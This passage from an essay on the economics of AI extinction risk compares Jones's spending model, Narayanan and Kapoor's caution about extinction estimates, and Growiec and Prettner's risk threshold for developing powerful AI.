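*T* is the number of years of spending, and *ξ* is the share of the avoidable risk that a full year's income would remove. *W* is the number of years of income people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and half of it is avoidable. He values the life people would have left after the decade at roughly 120 years of income, so *W* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6. With *T* = 10 and *ξ* = 0.5, the left side is about 4.2, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of income a year.

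If the risk is 0.1%, *W* falls to 0.06 and the left side to 0.42, so the country should spend nothing. But if a year's income would remove 90% of the avoidable risk instead of half, the left side is about 1.4 even at a 0.1% risk, and the country should spend a little over 1% of income a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people who care about extinction treat it as almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent everyone who might live in the future from existing. Any probability above zero could then justify almost any sacrifice. Jones's main results don't depend on this reasoning, since they count only people already alive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures, so they want a much better basis for that estimate.

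Whether to develop very powerful AI can also depend on whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 1%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. They find that a planner acting on behalf of humanity should give up the extra growth if the risk of extinction is above 0.28%. The planner might accept a higher risk if people's wellbeing could keep rising without limit as they became richer. The decision therefore also depends on how much that extra wealth would be worth, which extinction forecasts cannot determine.

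Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The $300 safeguard would fail this test unless it had some other benefit, because it is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.03%. The same reader who questioned their confidence asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. A less strict rule would be to buy any safeguard that is worthwhile across the range of credible estimates, but people would still have to agree on the range. A quarter of the tournament's superforecasters put the risk from AI so close to zero that they might consider even the $300 safeguard a waste of money.
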